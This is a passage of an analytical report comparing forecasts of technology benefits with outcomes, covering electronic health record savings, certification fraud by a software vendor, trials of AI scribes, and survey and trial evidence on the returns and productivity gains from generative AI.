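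The size of the error is harder to predict, because benefit shortfalls vary so much by project type. A buyer of AI would cut the forecast by 4% using roads as a guide, but by a third using railways. Railways may be the better match because they need people to change their habits, as Larkfield's assistant needs customers to type instead of phone. A wider road mostly serves people who already drive. Drivers could avoid the toll on Sydney's Lane Cove tunnel by taking another route, and its operator went bankrupt after fewer than half of the forecast cars used it. Nobody has tested this explanation on the 786 projects, and planners may instead have had stronger reasons to overstate the benefits of railways.

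The cost figures in the IT data apply less well to Larkfield because they leave out maintenance and operations, which make up most of its costs. Its business case could be badly wrong about those costs without the project counting as an overrun by Flyvbjerg's measure.

Software forecasts are easier to correct than tunnel traffic forecasts because a company can test software on a small scale first. Larkfield can put its assistant on 2% of chats and measure how many questions it resolves. If finance waited for that result before cutting the budget, the company would find much of the forecasting error before it could put pressure on safety review. The infrastructure record is most relevant to companies that, like Larkfield, commit first and run the pilot afterwards.

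Reference class forecasting corrects a forecast using the actual results of similar past projects, so it depends on finding projects that are similar enough. Larkfield would probably learn more from its own last ten software purchases than from 2,062 public works, provided that somebody had kept the business cases and checked them against the results.

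## Did electronic health records deliver the promised savings?

Few organisations check whether a computer system saved what its business case promised, but researchers have spent two decades measuring what happened when American hospitals replaced paper files with electronic health records. The records hold a patient's history, test results and prescriptions, and many systems let doctors order drugs and tests on screen. A well-known forecast of the savings came out before most hospitals had bought these systems.

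### How RAND reached $81 billion

In 2005 Hillestad, Bigelow and colleagues, who worked at or with the non-profit research organisation RAND, estimated in *Can Electronic Medical Record Systems Transform Health Care?* that electronic health records could eventually save the United States more than $81 billion a year. About $77 billion of that would come from efficiency and the rest from avoiding harmful reactions to drugs.

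They collected published reports of what electronic records had saved in particular hospitals and clinics, then scaled each saving up to similar providers across the country. They simulated adoption spreading from 2004 until 90% of hospitals and doctors had records at the end of 2018. In the final simulated year, shorter hospital stays accounted for $34.7 billion of the saving, lower drug spending for $14.5 billion and nurses' time for $13.7 billion. Over the 15 years, the records would save $627.5 billion through efficiency and cost about $115 billion, a benefit-cost ratio of 5.4.

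Hillestad and colleagues called these savings "potential", meaning what could be saved if providers adopted connected systems widely, used them effectively and made suitable changes to health care. They said they were not predicting what would happen.

The forecasters also treated studies that found no saving, or a loss, as probable cases of poor implementation. Suppose ten hospitals install electronic records, and five cut costs by 6% while five save nothing. The average saving is 3%, but a forecaster who excludes the second five as poorly implemented will report 6%. Including every published study might not have corrected the overestimate. *Unintended Consequences of Nationwide Electronic Health Record Adoption* describes early evaluations as mostly positive and suggests that negative results often went unpublished.

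Hillestad and colleagues were optimistic about faults as well as savings. A 2005 study had found that a computerised ordering system increased medication errors, but they assumed in a footnote that this would not happen with modern software and a carefully redesigned process. A manager at Pellworth might make the same kind of assumption.

Cerner, General Electric, Hewlett-Packard, Johnson & Johnson and Xerox paid for the work, and RAND (2003) named them as sponsors when the project began. Cerner sold electronic health records, so it stood to gain from a large forecast and from the advice that came with it. In a September 2005 briefing, *Can Information Technology Transform Health Care?*, Hillestad (2005) said that "Government should act now". An independent steering committee guided the project, and nothing suggests that the sponsors changed the figures.

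### From potential savings to public subsidies

Others soon dropped RAND's careful wording. The Commonwealth Fund (2005), a health foundation, announced in a news item that the systems "would slice $162 billion a year" from the national health care bill. That was double RAND's headline figure, and it replaced "could" with "would".

In June 2008 Barack Obama, then running for president, promised to lower a typical family's insurance premiums by up to $2,500 by the end of his first term, partly through electronic records. *Obama's Inflated Health 'Savings'* (Henig and Robertson, 2008) found that his campaign had counted the full $77 billion in savings that RAND forecast, though RAND did not expect savings that large until 2019. The campaign had also divided savings to government and employers among families as if they were all cuts in premiums. Hillestad told Henig and Robertson he was "not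 real confident" that adoption would reach 90% even by 2019.

The Congressional Budget Office's *Evidence on the Costs and Benefits of Health Information Technology* (2008) had already criticised RAND for estimating potential savings instead of likely ones. Most American doctors charge a fee for each service, so a clinic that avoids a duplicate scan may lose income. RAND had also counted savings from all the growth in adoption after 2004, although much of that growth would have happened without a new policy. Its estimate of the largest saving, from shorter hospital stays, relied on three studies, two of which covered a single hospital each and reported reductions of 5% and 30%.

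RAND replied that it had left out several benefits, and in *Some Concerns About the CBO Study* it criticised the Budget Office for not trying to put a value on better health and safety. RAND also objected that the Budget Office had offered no other way to measure the savings, according to Nextgov's *Feud erupts over forecasts of health IT's long-term costs* (2008). Peter Orszag, the Budget Office's director, answered in *The RAND health IT study redux* (2008) that he was concerned about the substance of the RAND study and, perhaps more, about how people had used it in the policy debate.

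In January 2009, when Congress was considering a bill to subsidise the records, the Congressional Budget Office (2009) estimated that the bill would reduce health costs by about 0.3% between 2011 and 2019. Americans were then spending roughly $2 trillion a year on health care, so the saving would be about $6 billion a year, less than a tenth of RAND's figure. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the Budget Office counted only the effect of the extra adoption that the bill would cause.

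Congress passed the HITECH Act in February 2009 as part of an economic stimulus package. The Congressional Research Service's *The Health Information Technology for Economic and Clinical Health (HITECH) Act* gives the expected cost to Medicare and Medicaid, the two large public insurance programmes, as $32.7 billion through 2019, and their expected savings as $12.5 billion. Lawmakers therefore approved the subsidies despite an official forecast that they would not pay for themselves in the federal budget.

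RAND's larger figure still helped win support. HIMSS, an industry association, was predicting savings of as much as $77 billion a year when the bill became law, according to Imaging Technology News. *Digital Records May Not Cut Health Costs, Study Cautions* (Lohr, 2012) describes the promise of savings as a major justification for the spending. But Congress also wanted to spend money quickly during a recession, so it might have subsidised the records even without RAND's forecast.

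The subsidies made it expensive to delay adopting electronic records. Bonuses began in 2011 and shrank over time, and providers without suitable records later faced penalties. The Congressional Budget Office expected Medicare's net payments to peak at $5 billion in 2013 and the penalties to exceed the bonuses from 2017. A hospital that spent an extra year testing its system could permanently lose a bonus, however much the records eventually saved. A correct savings forecast would not have removed that cost.

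### RAND's second look

Adoption rose fast after the subsidies began. *Pre-pandemic assessment* found that US hospitals' average adoption of the various record functions went from 36% in 2009 to 91% in 2019. RAND's assumption of 90% adoption was about right for hospitals.

Well before that, two other RAND researchers, Kellermann and Jones (2013), reviewed the forecast in *What It Will Take to Achieve the As-Yet-Unfulfilled Promises*. They found that quality and efficiency were only marginally better, if at all, and that annual health spending had grown from $2 trillion to $2.8 trillion. The rise in spending is weak evidence by itself, because spending might have grown faster without the records. But RAND's simulation had projected annual savings of $59 billion by 2013, its tenth year.

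Kellermann and Jones checked each condition that the 2005 team had attached to its forecast. Only 40% of doctors and 27% of hospitals were using even a basic system, and rival vendors' systems did not exchange data. Kellermann and Jones compared the records to frequent-flier cards, which work with one airline, and said patients needed something more like a bank card, which works in any cash machine. Doctors found the software hard to use. Insurers still mostly paid for each service, so vendors designed their products around billing. RAND's press release, *More Changes in Health Care Needed to Fulfill Promise* (2013), also lists providers' failure to reorganise their work as a reason the savings fell short.

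They concluded that the disappointment was "not because of shortcomings in their [colleagues'] analysis" and that the benefits should arrive once the conditions were met. On that reasoning, no result could count against the forecast, because any missing savings would mean that some condition was still unmet. Someone deciding on a subsidy in 2009 needed to know how likely the conditions were to be met. RAND's 2005 paper had already found that health care lacked most of the ingredients behind large productivity gains in other industries.

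Nextgov's *Where are the electronic health record savings?* reported a more positive view from a health department spokesman, who said the review showed how much progress providers had made. David Blumenthal, a former official at the department, said there was still strong evidence that the records could improve care and efficiency, but that existing systems did not always achieve this.

### What happened to costs and doctors' time

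The most informative studies follow the same hospitals before and after they adopt electronic records, since early adopters may differ from other hospitals in other ways. Agha (2014), in *The effects of health information technology on the costs and quality*, did this with 2.5 million Medicare admissions at about 3,900 hospitals from 1998 to 2005. Billed charges rose by about 1.3% after adoption, a marginally statistically significant increase. Agha found no savings even five years later, and little change in deaths, readmissions or harmful drug reactions.

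In *The Trillion Dollar Conundrum*, Dranove, Forman and colleagues (2012) studied the operating costs of thousands of hospitals from 1996 to 2009. They found that adopting electronic health records did not reduce costs on average. They then grouped the hospitals by how heavily local industry used IT, as a measure of how easily a hospital could find people to adapt the software to its work. Where IT skills were plentiful, costs rose at first but were 3.4% lower from three years after adoption of a basic system. Elsewhere, costs rose by up to 4% and were still higher after six years. For a hospital that spends $200 million a year, these changes amount to a saving of $6.8 million or an added cost of up to $8 million.

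The first group of hospitals followed the productivity J-curve. The others had as much time to catch up but did not, so time alone was not enough. A national average would also have been misleading for both groups.

*Association of electronic health records with cost savings in a national sample*, by contrast, found that admissions cost nearly 10% less at hospitals with advanced records. But it compared different hospitals at a single point in time, and those that could afford advanced records may already have been better run. The studies by Agha and by Dranove and colleagues reduce that problem by comparing each hospital with itself over time. However, both mostly cover hospitals that adopted records before the HITECH Act's subsidies, so neither measures the Act's effect.

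RAND also expected doctors to order fewer tests because they could see earlier results. Laboratory tests and outpatient radiology made up $7.9 billion of its forecast saving. In national data, *Electronic health records and the frequency of diagnostic test orders* (2017) found that doctors with electronic records ordered more tests than doctors without them. This may be because doctors with sicker patients adopted the records sooner, or because ordering on screen is easier than filling in a form.

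RAND probably also underestimated the cost of doctors' time. It assumed that doctors' offices would lose 15% of their productivity for three months. In *Allocation of Physician Time in Ambulatory Practice* (Sinsky et al., 2016), observers followed 57 American doctors for 430 hours and found that they spent 27% of their office day face to face with patients and 49% on records and desk work. The study had no comparison group using paper records, which also took time, so it can't show how much of the burden was new.

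A 2005 review by Poissant and colleagues, *The Impact of Electronic Health Records on Time Efficiency of Physicians and Nurses*, found that bedside computers cut the time nurses spent on documentation by about a quarter but raised doctors' documentation time by 17.5%. This partly supports RAND's forecast for nurses, though Hillestad and colleagues, who made the forecast, had warned that providers might use the efficiency gains to improve care instead of cutting costs.

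### Fewer deaths as systems matured

The best evidence that electronic records brought gains late comes from hospital death rates. Lin, Jha and Adler-Milstein (2018), in *Electronic Health Records Associated With Lower Hospital Mortality*, studied 3,249 hospitals from 2008 to 2013. They measured 30-day death rates among patients aged 65 and over, across 15 common conditions. A hospital's death rate was 0.11 percentage points higher for each record function it had at the start, such as electronic nursing notes or drug ordering. The rate then fell by 0.09 points a year for each of those functions as the hospital gained experience, and by a further 0.21 points a year for each function it added.

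On these figures, an existing function makes up for its initial disadvantage in a little over a year. UCSF's *Hospital Quality Improves Over Time with EHRs, Study Finds* (2018), a university press release, gives the initial disadvantage as 0.011 points, apparently a misprint.

The higher death rate at the start does not show that installing electronic records killed patients, because large and teaching hospitals were more likely to have them by 2008 and may treat sicker people. The later fall is harder to dismiss, but The Rheumatologist notes that the study was not a controlled experiment. The gains came mainly from small and non-teaching hospitals. The researchers suggested that buying records had prompted wider efforts to improve care at those hospitals, in which case the software caused only part of the improvement.

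*Effect of electronic records on mortality among patients* combined many studies and found a similar but less specific result. The odds of death were about 5% lower with electronic records, with a margin of error from 3% to 7%. The studies covered many kinds of system, from drug ordering to automatic alerts.

Fewer deaths may well matter more than the missing billions in savings. But they don't justify the return forecast, because a hospital can't use a lower death rate to cover a budget gap. Because the benefit arrives slowly, as the savings did at Larkfield, a few months of testing would lose little of it, and errors are most likely early on, while staff are still learning.

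### Two children's hospitals

In October 2002 the Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh introduced computerised ordering across the whole hospital in six days. *Unexpected Increased Mortality After Implementation of a Commercially Sold Computerized Physician Order Entry System* (Han et al., 2005) examined the 1,942 children transferred there over 18 months. Their death rate rose from 2.8% in the 13 months before the change to 6.6% in the five months after it. The rise remained after the researchers adjusted for how ill the children were.

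The new electronic ordering system could have slowed treatment in several ways. Staff had previously ordered drugs while a very sick child was still on the way, but now they had to wait until the child had arrived and been registered. Entering an order took longer than writing one, which kept doctors and nurses at the computer during the first minutes of care. The hospital had also moved its drugs from the intensive care unit to a central pharmacy. A reviewer who had walked through one emergency transfer with the staff could have found most of these problems.

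Seattle's children's hospital got a different result with the same commercial system. Del Beccaro and colleagues (2006), in *Computerized Provider Order Entry Implementation*, compared death rates in the hospital's intensive care unit in the 13 months before and after the system was introduced. The rate fell from 4.2% to 3.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. They attributed the result to careful design, preparation and support.

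The two studies suggest that how a hospital introduces a system can matter more than the software. But they cover only two hospitals, with different patients, and five months is a short time in which to count deaths. Neither study reports that a savings forecast hurried anyone, and Pittsburgh's launch came three years before RAND's forecast. The cases are evidence of the harm that careless preparation can do, which a hospital risks when it shortens its clinical checks.

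### Passing the certification test

Doctors and hospitals had to use certified software to collect the federal bonuses. Independent bodies tested each product for functions such as checking a new prescription against the patient's other drugs. Certification was a safety review in this report's sense, because a product that failed would have lost most of its market.

In May 2017 the US Department of Justice announced that eClinicalWorks, a large vendor of health records software, would pay $155 million to settle claims that it had cheated to get its software certified. Certification required the software to use standard drug codes, of which there are thousands. The government alleged that the company had typed in only the 16 codes that the test needed. It also alleged that the software did not always record imaging orders reliably or perform drug interaction checks. A technician who had worked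 on the system for New York City brought the case, and the company settled without admitting liability. In 2019 another vendor, Greenway Health, paid $57.25 million over similar allegations.

According to the government, the vendor went through the safety review but cheated, which made the review worthless. Doctors who bought the software had followed the rules, so a survey of skipped reviews would have missed the problem. The subsidies gave the vendor a clear motive to cheat, because its customers could claim a bonus only if they used certified software, and the bonuses shrank each year. RAND's inflated forecast had helped build support for those subsidies, so the forecast is linked to the alleged fraud, but only indirectly, through an act of Congress. A vendor might also have cheated if the subsidies had rested on a modest forecast.

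The case also shows a weakness of tests whose questions are known in advance. A company buying an AI system should be wary of relying on the vendor's scores on published tests. Larkfield's testing team would do better to use old customer questions that the vendor has never seen.

### AI tools that write the notes

Vendors now sell AI as a way to reduce the typing that electronic records brought. An AI scribe listens to a consultation, with the patient's permission, and drafts the note for the doctor to correct and sign. When Microsoft announced its Dragon Copilot assistant in 2025, it said that clinicians who used its earlier product, DAX, had reported in a survey that it saved them five minutes per consultation.

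Lukac and colleagues (2025), in *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, tested DAX and a rival, Nabla, in a randomised trial at the University of California, Los Angeles. They assigned 238 doctors to DAX, Nabla or their usual way of working for two months, and measured the time each doctor spent in the notes. Compared with the usual way of working, Nabla cut that time by 9.5% and DAX by 1.7%, which was too little to distinguish from no effect. If a note takes five minutes to write, 9.5% is about half a minute.

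Doctors used the scribes in only about a third of their visits, which accounts for much of the gap. If the whole saving came from those visits, Nabla cut the time spent writing the notes it drafted by roughly 30%. Low use would also have limited the savings from Larkfield's assistant, which 28% of customers tried. The advertised figure may also include time that the trial did not count as writing notes, and people who like a tool are more likely to answer a survey about it.

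*A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence to Improve Health Practitioner Well-Being* (Afshar and colleagues, 2025) found a larger gain. In this second trial, 66 clinicians at the University of Wisconsin's health system used an AI scribe made by Abridge, with groups starting at different times. Time spent on documentation fell by about half an hour a day, and the clinicians reported less exhaustion. Both trials were short and used software from 2024 and 2025, so today's tools may save more.

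The doctors in Los Angeles also reported that the drafts occasionally contained clinically significant mistakes. The main safety check is therefore the doctor who reads the draft before signing it. Suppose a clinic believes the advertisement and expects a doctor who sees 20 patients a day to save 100 minutes, so it books five more 20-minute appointments. If the scribe saves only half a minute per note, the doctor gains about ten minutes and is 90 minutes short. The easiest way to catch up would be to read the drafts less carefully, which could weaken the check without anyone deciding to skip a review. None of the trials tested whether this happens.

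## What companies have got from generative AI so far

Like RAND's forecast about health records, the best-known forecasts about generative AI estimate what the technology could bring if organisations used it widely and well. In March 2023, four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, economists at Goldman Sachs estimated that generative AI (software that produces text, code or images on request) could eventually raise the world's annual output by 7%. They also estimated that, once businesses had widely adopted it, it could add about 1.5 percentage points a year to US labour productivity growth for ten years. Three months later, the consultancy McKinsey estimated that it could be worth $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion a year across 63 uses, such as answering customers and writing software.

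The economist Daron Acemoglu reached a far lower figure in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He took about 20% of the work in the US economy to be of a kind that AI could do or help with, and assumed that companies would find it profitable to use AI for about 23% of that work within ten years. If AI cuts the cost of the work it takes on by about 14%, the gain in productivity over the ten years is

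0.20 × 0.23 × 0.144 ≈ 0.66%

Goldman's 1.5 points a year would compound to about 16% over the same period. The gap between that and Acemoglu's estimate is somewhat smaller than it looks, because he excluded gains that come from giving workers more equipment. He also relied on early evidence, including experiments with the tools of 2022 and 2023. If AI were profitable for twice as much work and saved twice as much on each task, his formula would give about 2.6%.

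Neither ten-year forecast period has ended, but *Firm Data on AI* (2026), a working paper by Yotzov, Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, offers an early check. Between November 2025 and January 2026 they surveyed almost 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. According to the website Development Corporate, 89% of the executives saw no effect of AI on their firm's sales per employee over the previous three years, and the average gain was 0.29%. If all of that gain came from the other 11% of firms, their average gain was about 2.6%.

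A gain of 0.29% in three years is about 0.1% a year, slightly faster than Acemoglu's pace and about a fifteenth of Goldman's. That doesn't refute Goldman's forecast, which begins only after wide adoption, and the 0.29% is the executives' estimate, not a measurement. The same executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the following three years, nearly five times the gain they reported so far. Nobody can check that forecast before the end of 2028.

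### Where the 95% came from

In the August 2025 Fortune article *MIT report*, Estrada (2025) wrote that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots were failing. Many other outlets repeated the figure, and people still cite it as proof that AI forecasts are inflated.

*The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025) is a report by four people who belonged to or worked with NANDA, an MIT Media Lab project that develops ways for AI agents to find and work with one another. They interviewed representatives of 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences, and reviewed more than 300 publicly announced company AI projects.

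The figure of 5%, or its complement of 95%, appears in several places in the report and describes something different in almost every one.

| Place in the report | What the figure describes |
|---|---|
| Opening sentence | 95% of organisations get "zero return" |
| A few lines later | 5% of pilots that companies have integrated into their work earn millions |
| Next paragraph | 5% of organisations got a custom or vendor-built tool into production |
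| Chapter on pilots | 5% of custom tools reach production |
| List of myths | 5% of enterprises use AI in their workflows at scale |

The third row has the most support, because a chart shows the steps behind it. Out of 100 organisations, 60 evaluated a custom or specialised AI tool, 20 ran a pilot and 5 put the tool to successful use. So 80 of the 95 "failures" never ran a pilot, and among the organisations that did, a quarter succeeded. For general chatbots such as ChatGPT, the same chart shows that 80 organisations evaluated one, 50 ran a pilot and 40 succeeded.

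The share of pilots that failed is a different figure, because one organisation can run many pilots. If the 20 organisations ran five pilots each, and the 5 successful ones had one success each, then 95% of pilots failed and Fortune's headline was correct, but only by coincidence. Challapally and colleagues asked the executives how many pilots they had launched and how many they had scaled up, but the report doesn't give the totals.

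The definition of success also changes between sections. A note under the chart defines it as a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit, as judged by users or executives. The appendix defines it as use beyond the pilot with measurable targets, and the researchers looked at returns six months after the pilot. A tool that broke even, or paid off in its ninth month, could miss either standard. The summary then describes the organisations that fell short as having no measurable effect on profit and, elsewhere, as getting zero return. The chapter on pilots calls this a "95% failure rate", which the press repeated.

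"No measurable return" is especially misleading where companies don't measure their returns. *Enterprises report AI maturity but struggle to show ROI* (Sugue, 2026) describes a survey of 500 technical decision-makers by the data-management company Komprise. In the survey, 68% rated their organisation's use of AI as maturing or mature, but on average only 28% had put a figure on its returns, so the other 72% may have had good returns, bad ones or none.

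The sample was also small. The podcast host Robert Wiblin points out that if the 5% comes from the 52 interviews, it represents two or three companies (Wiblin (2026)). With three successes out of 52, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 16%. Wiblin argues that a better headline would have been that a quarter of the companies that ran pilots succeeded. That figure is even less certain, because about ten of the 52 would have run a pilot, and three successes out of ten give an interval from about 7% to 65%.

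Another pair of figures in the report is hard to reconcile with either number. Tools that companies developed with an outside partner reached deployment about 67% of the time, and tools they built alone about 33% of the time, which would mean at least a third of all projects reached deployment. But a table gives almost the same numbers as shares of all deployments, and those would not measure how often each kind of project succeeds.

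The four people who wrote the report had an interest in its conclusion. They blamed the failures on AI tools that don't learn from feedback, recommended agents that do, named NANDA among the technologies that would make such agents possible, and warned that time to choose a vendor was running out. According to Wiblin, the four were an MIT professor and a postdoctoral fellow who worked on agent frameworks, a Microsoft product manager for AI agents, and the founder of a start-up in the same field. One of the four was also the report's only named reviewer.

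Raynovich (2025), in *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study*, objects that the report doesn't explain how the 95% was calculated. He has an interest too, since his firm, Futuriom, was building a database of more than 130 AI case studies, which he admits selects for success. He also quotes Kevin Werbach, a professor at the Wharton business school, who had read the report several times without finding the source of the 95% and wanted NANDA to publish its data or retract the report.

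A more basic weakness of the report is that Challapally and colleagues didn't ask companies what they had expected to gain, so even a reliable 95% figure could not show that anyone's forecast was too high.

NANDA's list of what kept pilots from growing is more useful. People at the 52 organisations gave the highest score to staff's unwillingness to adopt new tools, followed by worries about the quality of the output. The five obstacles in the chart do not include legal or security reviews, and the report calls it a myth that legal issues, data and risk are what hold AI back. This is weak evidence against the claim that slow reviews are what delays AI, because NANDA's researchers preferred a different explanation and the figures come from the same small sample.

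### Results against the business case

In August and September 2026, HFS Research and the technology company Rackspace surveyed 502 senior AI decision-makers at companies that had annual revenue of at least $100 million and had at least begun piloting AI. According to EconoTimes' *HFS Survey Finds 96% of Respondents Report Significant AI Governance Gaps*, 33% said their main AI programme had met or exceeded its business case. About 58% reported a more productive workforce, 42% lower costs and 21% a measurable rise in revenue.

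This is close to a direct test of return forecasts. If errors fell evenly on both sides, about half of programmes would meet or exceed their business case, so a third suggests that forecasts ran high. Choosing between proposals can produce that result without any optimism or deception. Suppose a committee compares two equally good proposals and funds the one with the higher estimate. If the estimates are unbiased, the funded proposal will meet its forecast only when both estimates were too low, which happens a quarter of the time. This is a mild form of the optimizer's curse, and it produces more disappointment than HFS found.

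HFS also split the answers by how far each company had gone. Among companies where AI worked in one business function, 37% said their programme had met its business case. The share was 28% where AI worked in several functions and 56% where it had become part of standard operations. The dip and recovery look like the productivity J-curve, but HFS warned that these are separate groups of companies, and that a company is more likely to make AI part of its standard operations if AI has already paid off. Following the same companies for several years would distinguish the two explanations.

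By contrast, 84% of IT leaders surveyed by Economist Impact, a research arm of the Economist's publisher, said their AI returns were beating the original estimates. Yet only 43% said their organisation required teams to track the effects of AI projects (*CIOs should beware the AI confidence trap*, CIO.com, 2026). At least 41% must therefore have claimed to beat the estimates without any such requirement.

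The 33% and the 84% describe nearly the same thing, and differences in wording can't easily explain such a large gap. Part of it may come from who answered. IT leaders often choose and install the systems, and someone without records can easily remember a lower estimate than the one in the business case. HFS asked about a specific programme and a specific document, which leaves less room for such errors. Its figure is probably the better one, although it also relies on what respondents said rather than on financial accounts.

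Each result also helps a company sell its products or services. Rackspace manages AI systems for other companies, so it benefits if executives think that AI disappoints when nobody manages it well. Databricks, which sells data and AI platforms, distributes Economist Enterprise's *Making AI Deliver*, which probably draws on the same survey as the CIO.com article. The report's selling point is that 97% of organisations with a "unified architecture", the kind of system Databricks sells, say their returns are ahead of plan.

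For McKinsey's latest annual survey, *The state of AI in 2026*, Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) questioned 1,719 people in 97 countries in May and June 2026. About 37% attributed some of their organisation's operating profit to AI, roughly the same as in 2025, although the share of AI-using organisations that were scaling it up had risen from 38% to 44%. Only 6% credited AI with at least 5% of operating profit and described its effect as significant, while 80% said that AI had made them more productive at work.

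The chip maker NVIDIA reports that 88% of respondents to its own survey said AI had increased revenue in some or all parts of their business. *Why You Can't Trust Most AI Studies* (Romero, 2025) compares the NANDA headline with a Wharton report from two months later, in which 75% of enterprises already had positive returns.

Much of the disagreement between the surveys disappears when one company answers all of them. A year after launch, for example, Larkfield's assistant resolves 25% of contacts instead of 40% and saves $1.8 million after costs.

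| Survey | Question | Larkfield's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Challapally and colleagues | Was there a marked and sustained effect six months after the pilot? | No, if the savings were still building up |
| HFS Research | Did the programme meet its business case? | No |
| Tinkoff and colleagues | Did AI add to operating profit? | Yes, unless emergency staff cost more than $1.8 million |
| Economist Impact | Did returns beat the original estimates? | Yes, if the IT director had privately expected 20% |
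| NVIDIA | Did AI raise revenue anywhere in the business? | Yes, if the sales team also uses AI and credits it with a few orders |

Larkfield's assistant is a reasonable investment, though it fell well short of its forecast. A journalist could report it as a success or a failure, depending on which survey they cited.

McKinsey's survey responses also suggest that Larkfield's business case was ambitious. Routine and difficult contacts together cost $12 million a year, and the forecast was a 30% cut in that total after the cost of the assistant. The actual cut was 15%. Tinkoff and colleagues asked how AI had changed costs in each business function, and no more than 7% of respondents reported a cut of 20% or more in any function. Most of those who saw savings put them at 10% or less. The comparison is rough because whole departments have costs that an assistant can't reduce, but a product manager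 who had seen these figures might have hesitated over 40%.

### Savings that take longer than a year

Deloitte's *AI ROI* reports a 2025 survey of 1,854 executives in Europe and the Middle East. Most said that a typical use of AI took two to four years to bring a satisfactory return, whereas companies usually expect technology to pay for itself in seven to twelve months. Only 6% had seen an AI project pay for itself within a year, and even among the most successful projects, just 13% did.

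These slow paybacks support the view that forecasts are early rather than wrong, at least for projects that eventually paid off. The survey is weaker evidence about the rest, since an executive whose project never paid off has no payback time to report. S&P Global (2025) similarly found that many organisations had concluded that their early investments in generative AI had not met their high expectations, even though the technology brought some value.

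Larkfield cut its budget on the assumption that the assistant would pay off from its first month. Very few of the executives Deloitte surveyed had an AI project that paid off so quickly.

### Job cuts that did not happen

In the McKinsey survey, 32% of respondents at organisations using AI said in mid-2025 that they expected it to shrink their workforce over the next year. In mid-2026, 14% said that it had. The pattern was the same among the 552 people who answered in both years, so a change in who took part doesn't explain the gap.

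The forecasts were wrong in both directions. In 2025, 13% of respondents expected AI to increase their workforce, but a year later 8% reported an increase. Two-thirds reported little or no change, compared with the 43% who had expected that. Respondents expected AI to change their organisations faster than it did, so they were not just too optimistic about savings.

Fewer job cuts than expected could be good news, since a company may use the time AI frees to serve more customers. But the savings forecast in a business case often depend on spending less on staff. The survey shows how many organisations missed their expectations, but not by how much money.

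Despite the disappointment, 39% of respondents in 2026 expected AI to reduce their workforce over the coming year, a larger share than in 2025. They may be right this time, because AI agents had improved a great deal over the previous year.

### Sixteen programmers and their forecasts

Surveys depend on people knowing what they have gained from AI, and a 2025 trial suggests that they often don't. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) describes the trial, which was run by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR recruited 16 experienced programmers who worked on large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and change. The programmers listed 246 tasks on projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and the researchers randomly decided, for each task, whether the programmer could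 use AI.

Before starting, the programmers forecast that AI would cut the time they needed by 24%, but they took 19% longer with it than without it. Specialists' forecasts were even further off. Economists predicted a 39% reduction and machine-learning researchers predicted 38%.

The programmers were still optimistic after the work was done, estimating that AI had saved them 20% of their time. If people can misjudge whether AI sped them up or slowed them down on tasks they have just finished, an IT leader at a company that doesn't track returns could be similarly wrong in saying that they are beating estimates.

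The trial is limited evidence about companies. It had 16 participants, who used AI tools from the first half of 2025 and knew their projects so well that the tools could help them less. The confidence interval for the slowdown ran from 2% to 39%.

METR started a larger trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones, covering more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that the returning programmers now took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. AI had probably gone from slowing programmers down to speeding them up, though both intervals include zero.

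METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some programmers refused to take part because they no longer wanted to do half of their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of the participants said they had left out some tasks for the same reason, and one avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. The study therefore missed some of the tasks on which AI helps most. The researchers had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, so programmers gave up less money by refusing. Some participants found it hard to record their time because they worked on something else while an agent ran.

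*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) starts from an overall time saving of about 6% and estimates savings of 5% to 25%, depending on the programmer and the task. One version that adjusts for tasks and people missing from the experiment gives about 20%, but it deliberately uses assumptions that favour large savings.

The trial was therefore a fair test of forecasts made in early 2025, but it is already a poor guide to the tools of late 2026. METR may also struggle to repeat it, because fewer people will agree to work without AI as it becomes more useful.

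METR then surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent said AI made them work three times as fast, but the median answers suggested it raised the value of their work by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. METR (2026) suggests that people use AI for tasks that are quick to do but not very important, such as building an interactive chart that nobody would otherwise have made. A business case that multiplies hours saved by an hourly wage, as Larkfield's did for each contact, does not account for this difference.

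The respondents also estimated that AI had raised the value of their work by 30% in March 2025, during the period when METR's first trial found a slowdown. The two groups were different people doing different work, so both results could be right, but the contrast gives some reason to doubt the estimates. METR's own staff, who knew about the trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven respondents claimed a tenfold gain on at least two questions. METR could check the published work of two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains. The median respondent forecast a gain of 2.5 times for March 2027.

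### Time saved and money saved

Other trials found clear gains. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) summarises several of them. Customer-service agents with an AI assistant became 14% to 15% more productive, and novices became 34% more productive. Programmers in one experiment finished a set task 56% faster. In field experiments at companies, programmers' output rose by 26%, with larger gains for recent hires. Researchers chose customer service and programming partly because these jobs suit AI well. The experienced programmers in METR's study are the group one would expect to gain least.

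Gains on selected tasks shrink when they are spread over a whole job. If an assistant makes a clerk 15% faster at work that takes up a fifth of the week, it saves 3% of the week. For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers in Denmark in 11 occupations that chatbots should affect strongly, including software developers, journalists and customer-support staff, and linked the answers to official records of pay and working hours. Users said that chatbots saved them a similar 3% or so of their working time, roughly an hour a week, but their pay and recorded hours had not changed detectably, and the data ruled out average effects larger than 1%.

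The records are stronger evidence than any executive's opinion, but they don't capture every way an employer can benefit. For example, staff may produce more while their pay and hours stay the same. The study also ended in 2024, before most companies used AI agents. Its finding still shows why it is risky to forecast savings from time alone. If 40 employees each save an hour a week, the total equals one full-time post, but the employer still pays all 40 and gains no money until someone leaves or the company sells more.

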